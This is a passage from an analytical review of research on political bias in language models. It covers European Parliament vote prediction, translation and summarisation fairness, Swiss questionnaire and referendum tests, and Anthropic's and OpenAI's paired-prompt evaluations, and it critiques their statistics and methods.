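### Some groups are easier to predict

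The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy for the seven political groups. The last column is an estimate of how one-sided each group's votes are in the balanced data.

| Group | GPT-4o's accuracy | Group's more common vote |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (radical left) | 75.2% | against, about 70% |
| Greens/EFA (green) | 66.2% | for, about 63% |
| Socialists and Democrats, or S&D (centre-left) | 88.1% | for, about 91% |
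| Renew (liberal) | 88.5% | for, about 88% |
| European People's Party, or EPP (centre-right) | 83.0% | for, about 75% |
| European Conservatives and Reformists, or ECR (right) | 83.8% | against, about 80% |
| Identity and Democracy, or ID (far right) | 86.1% | against, 92% |

The accuracy figures seem to come from the development set, because they match its group sizes exactly (100 of The Left's 133 speeches is 75.2 percent). This would explain why they do not average 84.2 percent. With about 140 speeches per group, the 22-point gap between the Greens and Renew is too large to be chance, but the 9-point gap between the Greens and The Left could be.

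It is unclear whether the gap between groups is a bias, because balancing the votes across the whole set did not balance them within each group. To get equal numbers of both answers, Yang and colleagues had to include a much larger share of the "against" votes than of the "for" votes. ID members often vote "against", so they gave 18 percent of the speeches in the development set but only 6 percent of those in the training data.

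ID's exact mix of votes follows from the published scores of the rule that predicts each group's most common vote. Those scores fit the development set if the rule answered "against" only for ID and was right for 258 of its 280 speeches. Answering "against" to every ID speech would therefore be right 92 percent of the time and beat GPT-4o. The other estimates are rough, and some could be ten points off. They are based on how much each group's share grew between the training data and the balanced sets, and they assume that the researchers drew speeches at random within each answer.

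Even so, the two columns are strongly correlated, at about 0.9 across the seven groups. GPT-4o did best on groups that nearly always vote the same way and worst on the Greens, whose votes split most evenly. This pattern could arise without the model favouring any group. GPT-4o was not given the speaker's group, but it may have inferred it from the speech. One-sided groups may also give clearer speeches, since a member who rejects almost everything from Brussels usually makes that position plain.

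Naming the speaker's group improved most models' accuracy for most groups, and Yang and colleagues suggest that this makes the predictions fairer. Gemini's accuracy for ECR rose from 76.1 to 86.9 percent. But a model can then rely on the group's reputation and give less weight to the speech, which would make its predictions less accurate for members who disagree with their group. GPT-4o's accuracy for the Greens rose only to 67.6 percent, probably because the Greens often split between "for" and "against", so knowing a speaker's group doesn't help much in predicting any one vote.

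A fairer comparison would measure accuracy separately for "for" and "against" votes within each group, then average the two. A model that always answered "against" on ID speeches would be right on all 258 "against" speeches and wrong on all 22 "for" speeches, so its average would be 50 percent instead of 92 percent. The benchmark would need more speeches, because 22 are too few for a reliable figure.

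### The claim of a left-centrist bias

Yang and colleagues conclude that all five models have a "left–centrist bias", because the models predicted left-leaning and centrist groups more accurately. They acknowledge that the far right was easier to predict than the far left. Their results support only half of the label. The table shows each model's average accuracy for the three groups to the left of Renew and for the three to its right.

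| Model | Left of Renew | Renew | Right of Renew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9% | 86.3% | 65.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.4% | 86.3% | 75.4% |
| Mistral Large | 71.6% | 82.5% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.8% | 80.6% | 78.7% |
| GPT-4o | 76.5% | 88.5% | 84.3% |

Four of the five models predicted the right-wing groups better than the left-wing ones, by 7 to 9 points, while Llama showed almost no difference. The centrist half of the label has more support, since every model did well on Renew, but that may be because Renew's members vote "for" most of the time. Llama's scores imply that it answered "for" to almost four speeches in five. It did well on the three groups that mostly vote "for" (S&D, Renew and the EPP) and badly on the rest.

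The label would be doubtful even if the models had handled the left-wing groups' speeches best, because a model can understand a party's speeches without sharing its views.

*ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that put the benchmark on an interactive website, examined the explanations that models gave for wrong predictions about ECR and ID members. The most common mistake was inferring the vote from a keyword, such as "for" from "climate" or "against" from "national sovereignty". Models also took criticism of a proposal as a wish to improve it, and answered "for" when unsure. These explanations may not reflect how the models reached their answers.

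Lin and colleagues say that accuracy drops most for ECR and ID, but in the original results, each model's lowest score is for the Greens or The Left. The same mistakes could easily affect left-wing speakers, who may vote against a climate law because they consider it too weak. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a member praises the lead negotiator for a carbon levy on imports but complains that the Commission's plan lacked ambition and was unfair to the poorest countries. Gemini predicted "for", but the member voted "against".

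Some errors come from the way the benchmark words the question. One example is a debate titled "The proposed repeal of the law banning female genital mutilation". The speaker condemned the repeal and ended by supporting a resolution against it, so the recorded vote was "for". GPT-4o correctly identified the speaker's view of the practice but answered "against", apparently because it treated the vote as being on the repeal rather than the resolution.

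### The far right in a different set of votes

In another experiment, the far right came last instead of near the top. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament*, Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier (2025) had models play 710 members in 47 important votes from 2024. The models received details such as the member's name, national party and group, along with speeches by the groups' representatives. All names were removed from the speeches.

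About 77 percent of the real votes were "for", and the researchers kept that imbalance. They used a weighted F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and accounts for both missed votes and false alarms for each answer, including abstentions. The table compares Llama 3.1 70B with a rule that always answers "for".

| Group | Always "for" | Llama 3.1 70B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&D | 0.909 | 0.924 | +0.015 |
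| Renew | 0.901 | 0.900 | −0.001 |
| Greens/EFA | 0.768 | 0.867 | +0.099 |
| EPP | 0.762 | 0.804 | +0.042 |
| The Left | 0.521 | 0.711 | +0.190 |
| ECR | 0.283 | 0.592 | +0.309 |
| ID | 0.135 | 0.529 | +0.394 |

The model's raw scores were best for the centre-left (S&D) and liberals (Renew) and worst for the far right (ID). Compared with a rule that ignores the proposal, however, the model improved most for ID and did no better for Renew. These improvements are also an imperfect measure of how well it handles each party's speeches, because the rule left little room for improvement for S&D and a great deal for ID.

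The results may differ from EuroParlVote's partly because Kreutner and colleagues gave the models different information and counted abstentions, which Llama almost never predicted. Another obvious possible cause is the mix of votes. Always predicting "for" does badly on ID in both datasets, while always predicting "against" does very well on ID in EuroParlVote.

Kreutner and colleagues also compared each group's predicted majority position with its real one. Llama expected The Left to support an aid programme for Ukraine and a European system for sharing health data, but The Left opposed both. It also expected ECR to support a law on the energy performance of buildings, which ECR opposed. In each case, the predicted position was closer to the Parliament's mainstream than the group's real position was.

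For ID, the errors were often in the opposite direction. For example, Llama predicted that the group would oppose new rules on ozone-depleting substances, but ID supported them. A count of such errors by direction would be better evidence of unequal handling than an overall accuracy score.

### Ranking translations with Borda counts

Translation avoids the problem of predictable votes, because a sentence is no easier to translate when its speaker always votes the same way. In Lerner and Yvon's translation study, released in 2025 and published in May 2026, five models translated 23,386 sentences from debates held in 2011. Each sentence exists in 21 languages, which gives 420 language pairs and about 9.8 million translations per model. The models were Gemma 3 4B, two sizes of Qwen3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. They received one sentence at a time, with no speaker or party attached, so a party's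 name could not affect the translation.

Lerner and Yvon scored the translations with BLEU and COMET. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with the official one, on a scale from 0 to 100. COMET uses a neural network to estimate quality from the source sentence, the translation and the official version.

Neither score is comparable across language pairs. Llama 3.1 70B scored 48.7 BLEU when translating Spanish into English but only 15.7 when translating it into Estonian, partly because of how BLEU counts words in different languages. Lerner and Yvon therefore ranked the political groups within each pair and combined the rankings with a Borda count, originally a voting system. The lowest-scoring group in a pair gets 0 points, the next gets 1, and so on. The table shows an invented example with three parties.

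| Language pair | BLEU for A, B and C | Points for A, B and C |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish to English | 49, 48, 46 | 2, 1, 0 |
| German to Estonian | 15.3, 15.2, 15.1 | 2, 1, 0 |
| Greek to Danish | 22, 24, 21 | 1, 2, 0 |
| Average points | | 1.67, 1.33, 0 |

If the rankings were random, each party would average 1 point. With the eight groups in the real study, points run from 0 to 7, so a fair model would give every group an average of 3.5. The method ignores the size of the gaps between parties. In the example, party C trails party A by 3 BLEU points in Spanish to English and by 0.2 in German to Estonian, but it loses the same number of ranking points for both.

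These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in the study. The last column gives the average BLEU score for translations into English.

| Group in 2011 | Borda count (BLEU) | Borda count (COMET) | BLEU into English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radical left | 1.06 | 0.34 | 39.8 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 5.08 | 5.47 | 41.6 |
| Greens/EFA | 3.81 | 1.06 | 39.9 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 4.73 | 5.16 | 41.1 |
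| European People's Party | 4.65 | 5.81 | 41.3 |
| Conservatives and Reformists | 3.33 | 4.32 | 40.1 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 3.33 | 3.44 | 41.5 |
| Unattached members | 2.00 | 2.40 | 39.8 |

The large centre-left, liberal and centre-right groups did best, and the radical left and unattached members did badly. Scores did not rise or fall steadily from left to right, because the social democrats were near the top while the radical left was last. The other four models gave similar results. The Greens' position depends on the measure. They were slightly above a fair score on BLEU but second from last on COMET, below even the unattached members.

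### Small gaps and strong rankings

The Borda counts make the differences look larger than they are. In translation into English, the best-served group scores 1.8 BLEU points higher than the worst-served. The Eurosceptic right scores almost the same as the social democrats, although it is not an establishment group. Across the 21 target languages, the gap between the best and worst group ranges from 0.9 points for Romanian to 3.7 for German.

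The language of a speech affects translation quality much more than the speaker's party does. Llama scored 48.7 when translating from Romanian into English and 33.2 from Lithuanian, a difference more than eight times as large as the gap between parties. A Lithuanian social democrat's speech may well be translated into English less well than a Spanish communist's.

Such small gaps can produce such strong rankings because the same sentences appear in all 420 pairs, which makes the rankings closer to one comparison repeated many times than to 420 independent ones. If radical-left members happened to use longer sentences or more unusual idioms in 2011, for example, their speeches would be harder to translate in almost every pair. They would then repeatedly rank near the bottom, even if the model had no particular weakness on radical-left politics.

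Lerner and Yvon checked two possible sources of difficulty, topic and original language. They used a two-way analysis of variance, which tests whether the parties' scores still differ after allowing for another factor. They used the parliamentary committee recorded for each sentence as a stand-in for topic. Topic had its own effect, but the party effect remained statistically significant in 255 to 331 of the 420 pairs with BLEU, depending on the model, and in at least 405 with COMET.

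The original language of the speech also had a separate effect. After allowing for it, the party effect was significant in 179 to 287 pairs with BLEU and again in at least 405 with COMET. The lowest figure, 179 for Qwen3 4B, is less than half of the pairs, so Lerner and Yvon's statement that the party effect holds for most pairs is not true for every model and measure.

These checks make it less likely that topic or language alone explains the gap, but they don't rule out other causes. The researchers tested topic and language separately, and a committee is a broad category. Two members may both speak on foreign affairs while one reads out a diplomatic formula and the other attacks an arms deal. Also, with more than 23,000 sentences, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

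Most of the source texts were official translations rather than the politicians' own words. For each sentence, only 20 of the 420 language pairs start from the language the member spoke. Another 20 go back into that language, and the remaining 380 go from one official translation to another. Removing the pairs that go back into the original language did not change the results. But if official translators smoothed out some members' speeches more than others', the scores would partly measure the translators' work.

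The Borda counts of the two Llama models correlate at 0.98, although the larger model translates better overall. Lerner and Yvon take this as a sign that the political bias persists as models grow. But we would also expect similar rankings if some groups' sentences were harder for any model to translate. A Borda count also ignores the size of the gap between groups, so the gap could shrink by half without changing the count.

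Human translators could rate how hard a sample of sentences is to translate, without knowing who said them. If the models still translated the radical left's sentences worse than equally difficult ones from other parties, the cause would probably be a weakness in handling the radical left's language, perhaps because the models saw less of it in training. Lerner and Yvon want human judgements to confirm their results before anyone acts on them.

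A member whose speech reaches Danish voters in a poorer translation is served worse, whether the model saw too few radical-left texts or the speech was difficult to translate. Developers would need to know which, because the two causes would require different remedies.

### Who gets into the summary

Summaries of debates produce a different pattern. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. The models, which included GPT-5 and two versions of Claude, were newer than those in the other experiments.

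A good summary has to record who said what, but ordinary quality scores can miss a failure to do so. The researchers therefore had another model, Qwen3, extract everything each summary attributed to a given speaker, then measured how similar in meaning the extract was to the original speech. Human annotators checked 30 of the extracts and judged them accurate 96 percent of the time.

The Claude models represented speakers from left-of-centre groups more fully than other speakers. The difference was mainly in how much of each speech the summaries included, rather than in false claims about what was said. Phi-4, a smaller Microsoft model, at first left out so many people who spoke in the middle of debates that no party difference was visible. When the researchers had it summarise each speech separately before combining the results, it included more speakers, and a similar advantage for left-of-centre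 groups appeared.

Speaking order also mattered. Most models covered speeches in the middle of the debate less well, and telling them to give all speakers equal attention did not solve the problem. Cunningham and colleagues accounted for speaking order when they compared parties, but not for language. They had found that models summarized speeches in less widely used languages less faithfully, so a group with many members from smaller countries could fare worse for that reason. Differences in subject could also matter, if some kinds of argument are easier for models to condense.

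Translation mainly favours the large groups on both sides of the centre, while summarisation mainly favours the left of centre. A developer who tested only one of these services could not reliably predict which groups the other would favour.

### Outsiders on a left-right scale

Sorting the translation results into left and right would hide most of the pattern. With BLEU, Llama 3.1 70B's translations have an average Borda count of 3.3 for the radical left, social democrats and Greens, and 3.8 for the three right-wing groups. These similar averages hide a wide gap within the left, between the radical left at 1.1 and the social democrats at 5.1. With COMET, the averages are 2.3 and 4.5, but the social democrats still have one of the highest counts, so the disadvantage does not extend to the whole left.

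A comparison on a left-right scale would leave out the unattached members, who belonged to no political group. In 2011 they included the French Front National as well as members who had little in common with it, so they had no shared position on that scale. In all five models, their translations ranked below a fair score on both measures.

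## Two Swiss tests that disagree about the same models

Switzerland has two separate records of party positions on policy, which allows a check that the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions do not. Before national elections, candidates fill in a public questionnaire called Smartvote. Citizens also vote on federal proposals up to four times a year, and the parties publish a recommendation on each. In *The Invisible Coalition Partner*, also circulated as *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave language models both the questionnaire and the referendums. The models looked centre-left on the questionnaire and centrist on the referendums.

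### The questionnaire

The 2023 Smartvote questionnaire has 75 questions. Barmettler dropped eight that ask people to divide up a budget and put the other 67, in German, to 66 models from 27 families. Each model answered yes (scored 100), rather yes (75), rather no (25) or no (0). Barmettler compared the models with the 184 members of the National Council, the 200-seat lower house, who had answered the same questions.

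Barmettler drew a political map using principal component analysis, which gives each question a weight and adds up each member's weighted answers. The weights are set to make the totals differ as much as possible between members, so questions that divide members along the same lines dominate. This total, called the first component, captured 58 percent of the variation in members' answers and put the parties in almost their usual left-right order. Barmettler built the map without the models' answers and then placed the models on it.

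All 66 models were in a small area to the left of the parliament's average. The nearest party was the Social Democrats (SP) for 25 of them, the Green Liberals (GLP) for 21 and the centrist party Die Mitte for 20. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference.

Barmettler also calculated how closely each model agreed with each of six parties. From left to right, these are the SP, the Greens, the GLP, Die Mitte, the liberal FDP and the right-wing Swiss People's Party (SVP). The rank correlation between the parties' positions in this order and a model's agreement with them is −1 if agreement falls at every step to the right and +1 if it rises at every step. It averaged −0.77 for the eight flagship models that also completed the second test.

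### The referendums

In the second test, nine flagship models from early 2026 voted yes or no on 48 federal proposals. The prompts came in three lengths and four languages, and used text from the official booklet that every Swiss voter receives. The main results come from the shortest German version. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused to answer almost all of those prompts, which left eight models. A model counted as agreeing with a party when its vote matched the party's recommendation.

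On the referendums, the average rank correlation was +0.34. Five of the eight models agreed most with Die Mitte, so the positive sign does not mean that the models had moved to the right-wing end. Their agreement with the SP was 4 points higher than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points lower on the referendums.

All eight models moved in the same direction between the tests. If each model were equally likely to move either way, this would happen by chance once in 128 times. That gives a p-value of 0.008, the lowest this statistical test can produce with eight models. But all eight voted on the same 48 proposals and faced the same party recommendations. The result is therefore evidence that other models would move the same way on these proposals, and only weak evidence about how models would move on different ones.

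### A failure of convergent validity

A model's place on the questionnaire map did not predict how much more it agreed with the SP than with the SVP on referendums. Barmettler found a correlation of −0.25 between the two measures, with a p-value of 0.55. If both tests measured a general political leaning, a model that looked left-wing on one should also look left-wing on the other.

That correlation is weak evidence by itself, because with eight models a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant. The flagships also answered the questionnaire so similarly that there was little to rank. They agreed with one another more than members of the same party did. The shift in the parties they matched, from left to centre, is better evidence that the tests measure different things.

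Politicians seem to be more consistent than the models. Smartvote compared members' questionnaire answers with their votes in parliament from 2019 to 2023 and found that they mostly matched. The comparison didn't include referendums, but the answers evidently predict to some extent how people later vote.

A researcher who had run only one of the Swiss tests would have had no reason to expect a different result from the other. The same applies to the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish benchmarks, each of which is a single test. Their results describe how models vote on motions in one format, and a second test would need to produce similar results before anyone could call that a model's political leaning. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) argues that a model that supports both sides of the political spectrum cannot be placed reliably on an ideological scale.

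Products built on the same models may also differ. In 2026 the SVP campaigned for an initiative to keep Switzerland's population below ten million. Swissinfo's *How Google's AI-generated overviews shape Swiss democracy* reports an analysis of the issue by the advertising agency Feinheit. In that analysis, ChatGPT and Gemini gave more prominence to arguments against the initiative, while Google's AI search summaries favored it.

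### Do trade-offs explain the shift?

Barmettler's preferred explanation is that the questionnaire covers principles, while a referendum presents a specific law with drawbacks and opponents. On this explanation, models answer more cautiously when faced with trade-offs, which brings them closer to the centre-right, the side that more often defends the status quo. If this is right, models should shift to the right on any test that includes counterarguments.

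The questionnaire results already contradict that prediction. The prompts included arguments for and against each proposal, and the models still agreed most with the left. Their answers were also more left-wing than on the referendum test, where, according to the paper's description of the method, the short prompts contained only a summary and only the longest version included the arguments.

The short prompts may have included arguments after all. The Federal Chancellery's design guide for the booklet, *Gestaltungskonzept Erläuterungen des Bundesrates*, gives each proposal a two-page opening chapter with facts on the left and both sides' arguments on the right, the government's first. If the models saw that whole chapter, both tests included arguments, so the presence of arguments can't explain the difference. The government's case might have influenced the votes, though. DeepSeek voted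 as the government recommended 89 percent of the time.

Longer prompts also changed little. Across the three lengths, models gave the same answer on 81 to 96 percent of proposals.

Smartvote's questions are only partly abstract. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025) describes a mix of questions about broad values, such as whether everyone benefits from a free market in the long run, and questions about specific policies. One question in the study proposes a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month, which is as concrete as many referendums. Comparing models' answers to the two kinds of question would directly test whether abstraction explains the disagreement, without changing anything else.

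Subject matter could also explain some of the disagreement. On the questionnaire, models were clearly to the left of parliament in nine policy areas, including health and the environment, but not in four others, including security and foreign relations. Referendums on a different mix of subjects could shift the results even if the models' views stayed the same.

### The change of answer scale

The questionnaire had four possible answers and the referendums had two. Agreement on the questionnaire was 100 minus a penalty based on the squared distance between answers. If a model's answer is "rather no" and a politician's is "rather yes", they are 50 points apart, which counts as 75 percent agreement on the questionnaire but would be a disagreement in a referendum.

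Barmettler accepts that this lowers agreement on the referendums but argues that it could only flatten the left-right pattern, not reverse it. An invented example shows that a reversal is possible.

| Question | Model | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rather no | rather yes | no |
| 2 | rather no | rather yes | no |
| 3 | no | no | yes |
| Agreement on four-point scale | | 83.3% | 62.5% |
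| Agreement as yes or no | | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The model is closer to party A on the first measure and to party B on the second, even though its answers are the same. Whether this happened in the Swiss data is unknown, but it would be easy to check by reducing the existing questionnaire answers to yes and no and recalculating agreement. Models may also answer differently when "rather yes" is unavailable, which this check would not detect. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's choice.

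It would be useful to run the same comparison on the Green Liberals, since many models resembled them on the questionnaire. If the party's own questionnaire answers are closest to the left but its referendum recommendations are closest to the centre, the shift comes from the tests rather than from anything peculiar to language models.

### Two models that almost always voted no

Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals (94 percent) and Mistral Large on 40 (83 percent). The political direction of the proposal made little difference. Grok rejected 91 percent of the proposals that the left supported and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 percent and 88 percent, respectively. Barmettler calls this change-aversion, because a no vote in a Swiss referendum normally keeps the law as it is.

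Like the model that always votes "for" on Dutch motions, a model that always votes no can appear to have a political leaning. Of the 48 proposals, 23 were progressive, 17 conservative and 8 mixed. If left and right opposed each other on all the progressive and conservative proposals, a voter that rejected everything would agree with the right on 23 and with the left on 17. Part of the average shift away from the left may therefore come from these two models. Constant rejection can't explain the results of the other six, which voted yes 45 to 65 percent of the time. The published scores imply that Swiss voters approved 22 of the 48 proposals, or 46 percent, so most of the models rejected proposals no more often than the public did.

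Swiss voting history would not justify rejecting every proposal. The Federal Statistical Office's leaflet *Politics* (2024) shows that voters have accepted only 11 percent of popular initiatives, which citizens launch by collecting signatures, but 58 percent of the laws put to an optional referendum.

The no votes may reflect the answer format more than a dislike of change. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models classify legal texts, either by choosing between two named options, such as "valid" and "void", or by answering a yes-or-no question. In English, all five gave more negative answers to the yes-or-no version. Braun concludes that models favour the word "no" whatever it means. In the published counts, however, models asked whether they disagreed with a statement said "yes" more often than their choices between named options implied, which suggests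 they were rejecting the statement rather than favouring a word.

In German, the language of the main Swiss test, the pattern was inconsistent across models but strong in Mistral Small, a smaller relative of one of the two no-voters. Mistral Small judged 163 of 755 German contract clauses void when it chose between the two labels, but between 490 and 600 void, depending on the wording, when it had to answer yes or no. A preference for the status quo would not explain this difference, because contract clauses don't involve a status quo.

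A researcher could separate the two explanations by asking models to choose between "adopt the new law" and "keep the current law". Grok's share of yes votes rose from 6 to 25 percent when it was given the full booklet text, which suggests that its position was not firm.

### Different answers in different languages

Each proposal came in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which has about 60,000 speakers. The table shows how often each model gave the same answer in all four languages, along with its results on the short German prompts. Close votes are those in which the winning side got less than 55 percent of the vote.

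| Model | Same answer in all four languages | Yes votes | Matched the referendum result | Matched the 13 close results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 48% | 98% | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 50% | 96% | 12 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83% | 45% | 85% | 9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 83% | 6% | 60% | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81% | 54% | 70% | 5 |
| Command A | 77% | 50% | 79% | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58% | 65% | 73% | 8 |
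| Mistral Large | 50% | 17% | 71% | 7 |

Llama voted yes on 65 percent of proposals in German and 94 percent in Italian. Mistral went from 17 percent in German to 82 percent in Romansh, though it answered only about 28 of the 48 Romansh prompts. Counting every refusal as a no would bring the Romansh figure down to 48 percent, still far above the German one. (The paper gives 41 percent, but 82 percent of 28 answers is 23 votes out of 48.)

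French-speaking and German-speaking cantons often vote differently, so a model might have learned to answer in each language as its speakers would. Barmettler found no sign of this, because the differences between models' German and French answers did not follow those between the cantons. The models' weaker command of the smaller languages is a more likely cause of the differing answers.

Refusals were uneven too. Gemini refused less often in the other languages and when it received more text, while Grok refused mostly in French and more often with more text. Some of these may not have been actual refusals, because the software also counted ambiguous or long answers as refusals. Refusals also make the consistency figures hard to trust. Grok refused half of the short French prompts, so it could have given the same answer in all four languages on 83 percent of proposals only if the calculation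 left refusals out.

The questionnaire was only in German, so nobody knows whether Mistral or Llama would look centre-left on it in Italian or Romansh. Language doesn't explain the disagreement between the two tests, since the main referendum results also come from German prompts.

### Remembering the results

Language models are trained on text that includes news reports and public records, so a model's answer about a referendum may reflect the recorded result instead of the content of the proposal. Swiss votes are especially easy to look up. *Wer wird bei Volksabstimmungen gemolken?* (Schaub 2023) describes Swissvotes, a free online database that holds the official booklets, the party recommendations and the results of every federal vote since 1848. The training data of a model that used such material could include both the test questions and the answers.

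GPT-5.4 matched the result of 47 of the 48 referendums, and Claude matched 46. Following the government's advice would not normally produce so many matches, since Wagschal found in *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz und die Wirkung auf die Staatstätigkeit* that the government's recommendations matched 82 percent of results between 2000 and 2022. Even more suspiciously, GPT-5.4 and Claude each matched 12 of the 13 close votes, which someone tossing a coin would do about once in 600 attempts. No other model matched more than 9.

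Barmettler calls memorisation the most serious problem for the comparison with referendum results. A model that remembered every result and voted accordingly would agree with each party exactly as often as that party's recommendations matched the results, and Wagschal gives those rates for 2000 to 2022. This contradicts Barmettler's reason for ruling out memorisation as an explanation for the shift from left to centre, which is that remembering a result does not determine which party a model agrees with.

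| Party, from left to right | Recommendations that matched the result |
|---|---|
| SP | 50.3% |
| Greens | 47.0% |
| GLP | 71.7% |
| Die Mitte (until 2020 CVP) | 79.1% |
| FDP | 78.6% |
| SVP | 61.6% |

The parties' success rates peak at Die Mitte, and their rank correlation with the left-right order is +0.54. A model that answered purely from memory of the results would therefore look centrist, and would show a larger shift than the models' average of +0.34. The rates for the 48 votes in the study will differ somewhat, since most of them took place later or at the very end of the period. But GPT-5.4 missed only one result, so its agreement with each party must be within one vote of that party's success rate, whatever the reason for its answers.

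Memory does not explain the lower-ranked models' answers well. DeepSeek matched only 70 percent of results yet agreed with Die Mitte on 88 percent of proposals, which looks more like following the government than remembering results. Mistral and Llama changed their answers between languages, whereas a model that remembered a result should give the same answer in each. The two models that matched the results best were also the most consistent across languages. Memory would produce this pattern, but more capable models might do well on both measures anyway.

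To check for memorisation, Barmettler compared how often each model matched the results of votes held before and after its release, since a model cannot have learned a result that did not yet exist. The paper reports figures for two models, each with 40 earlier votes and 8 later ones. Command A matched 80 percent of the earlier results and 75 percent of the later ones, while Llama matched 75 percent and 62.5 percent. Neither drop was statistically significant.

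With eight later votes, the check could have detected only a very large drop. Llama would have had to match just two of the eight, and Command A three. The check also leaves out GPT-5.4 and Claude, the models most likely to have memorized the results. According to the paper, its votes end in February 2025, but Command A and Llama came out in March and April 2025, so the eight later votes must postdate those releases. The last four were probably those of 8 March 2026 in GLP Schweiz's *Parolenspiegel* (2026), the party's list of its recommendations and the results. Models released in early 2026 had few or no later votes to be tested on.

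Release dates are also an imprecise cutoff because training data usually ends months earlier. Votes held in between count as "before" although the model cannot have learned their results. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which studied whether models can infer American voters' race from their names, made a more precise comparison by using the developers' stated end dates for the training data and skipping the following month. One model correctly inferred the race of 81.5 percent of 675 voters who had registered later and 82.6 percent of those who had registered earlier. The sample was large enough to rule out a drop of more than 5 points.

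Even this depends on developers giving the right dates, which Kreutner and colleagues note that outsiders cannot verify. They add that a model's training data may include earlier votes on similar proposals. Switzerland also holds only about ten federal votes a year, so collecting 675 new ones would take roughly 70 years. GLP Schweiz lists just two between March and July 2026. A quicker check would be to ask each model for the result of every past referendum, without showing it the booklet, and then recalculate its agreement with the parties using only the votes whose results it got wrong or could not give.

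## Tests of equal treatment that need no party scale

The Swiss results show how much a model's place among the parties depends on the test. Companies that build language models mostly avoid placing them and instead ask a model for the same kind of help on behalf of opposing political sides, then compare the answers. The European Parliament comparisons also test equal treatment, but they use material from politicians, while the companies write their own.

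### Anthropic's paired prompts

*Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. The test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from persuasive essays to jokes. An automated grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads both answers in a pair and checks whether they are even-handed, whether each acknowledges opposing views, and whether the model refused. Answers are even-handed if both are helpful and offer similar depth and strength of evidence.

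eWeek's *Anthropic: How to Spot AI Bias*, a news article about the test, illustrates it with the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. One request asks the model to argue that the law strengthens healthcare, and the other that it weakens healthcare. The table applies the criteria to four invented pairs of answers.

| Answer for "strengthens" | Answer for "weakens" | Even-handed | Answers with opposing views | Refusals |
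|---|---|---|---|---|
| three full paragraphs | three full paragraphs | yes | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| three full paragraphs | four bullet points and a caveat | no | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| three full paragraphs | refusal | no | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| refusal | refusal | no | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The last pair treats both sides alike but still fails, because the criterion also requires helpful answers.

In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94, GPT-5 scored 89 and Llama 4 Maverick scored 66. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models. The models were also tested under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's system prompt told it to be even-handed,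 and Anthropic has found that such prompts can noticeably change the results.

These scores don't show which side got the worse answers. If 94 percent means that 94 percent of pairs passed, Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed about 81 pairs. Those failures would be a clear bias if conservatives got the worse answer every time, but mostly noise if both sides got the worse answer equally often. The other two criteria have the same problem. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46 percent of its answers, the highest figure in the test, but a model that added caveats to every conservative argument and to no liberal one would score higher, at 50 percent. Anthropic has published the prompts and the grader's instructions, so other researchers could rerun the test and report the results by side.

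Anthropic checked the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, against other models, and GPT-5 agreed with it on 92 percent of even-handedness judgements. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other on only 85 percent. But most pairs pass, so graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random, about the average pass rate across the six models, would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

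The graders differed most on Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user asked. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether evasion counts as unequal treatment.

The two requests in a pair may also differ in difficulty. Some requests are for research that supports a claim. If most of the research favours one side, an accurate model will have more to cite for that side, and the grader may penalise it for being accurate. Chen and colleagues' test of entity bias avoids this problem by keeping the motion the same and changing only the party's name.

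### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) starts from a definition of bias instead of pairs, listing five faults: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side when several legitimate views exist, and refusing political questions without good reason. GPT-5 thinking, a version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering, grades each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1.

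The test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics. The five versions range from an emotionally charged liberal question through a neutral one to an emotionally charged conservative one. The models showed little bias on neutral or mildly slanted questions and moderate bias on charged ones. Among older models, the worst-case scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. OpenAI reports separately that the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower on bias than its earlier models.

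Charged liberal questions affected the answers more than charged conservative ones. This could be a political asymmetry in the models, but the paired questions differ in more than their political side. In OpenAI's example about the border, the liberal version accuses the government of racism and mentions children dying, while the conservative version describes an invasion and asks why the country does not use its military. Readers from both parties could rate how charged each question is, which would show whether the two sets are equally provocative.

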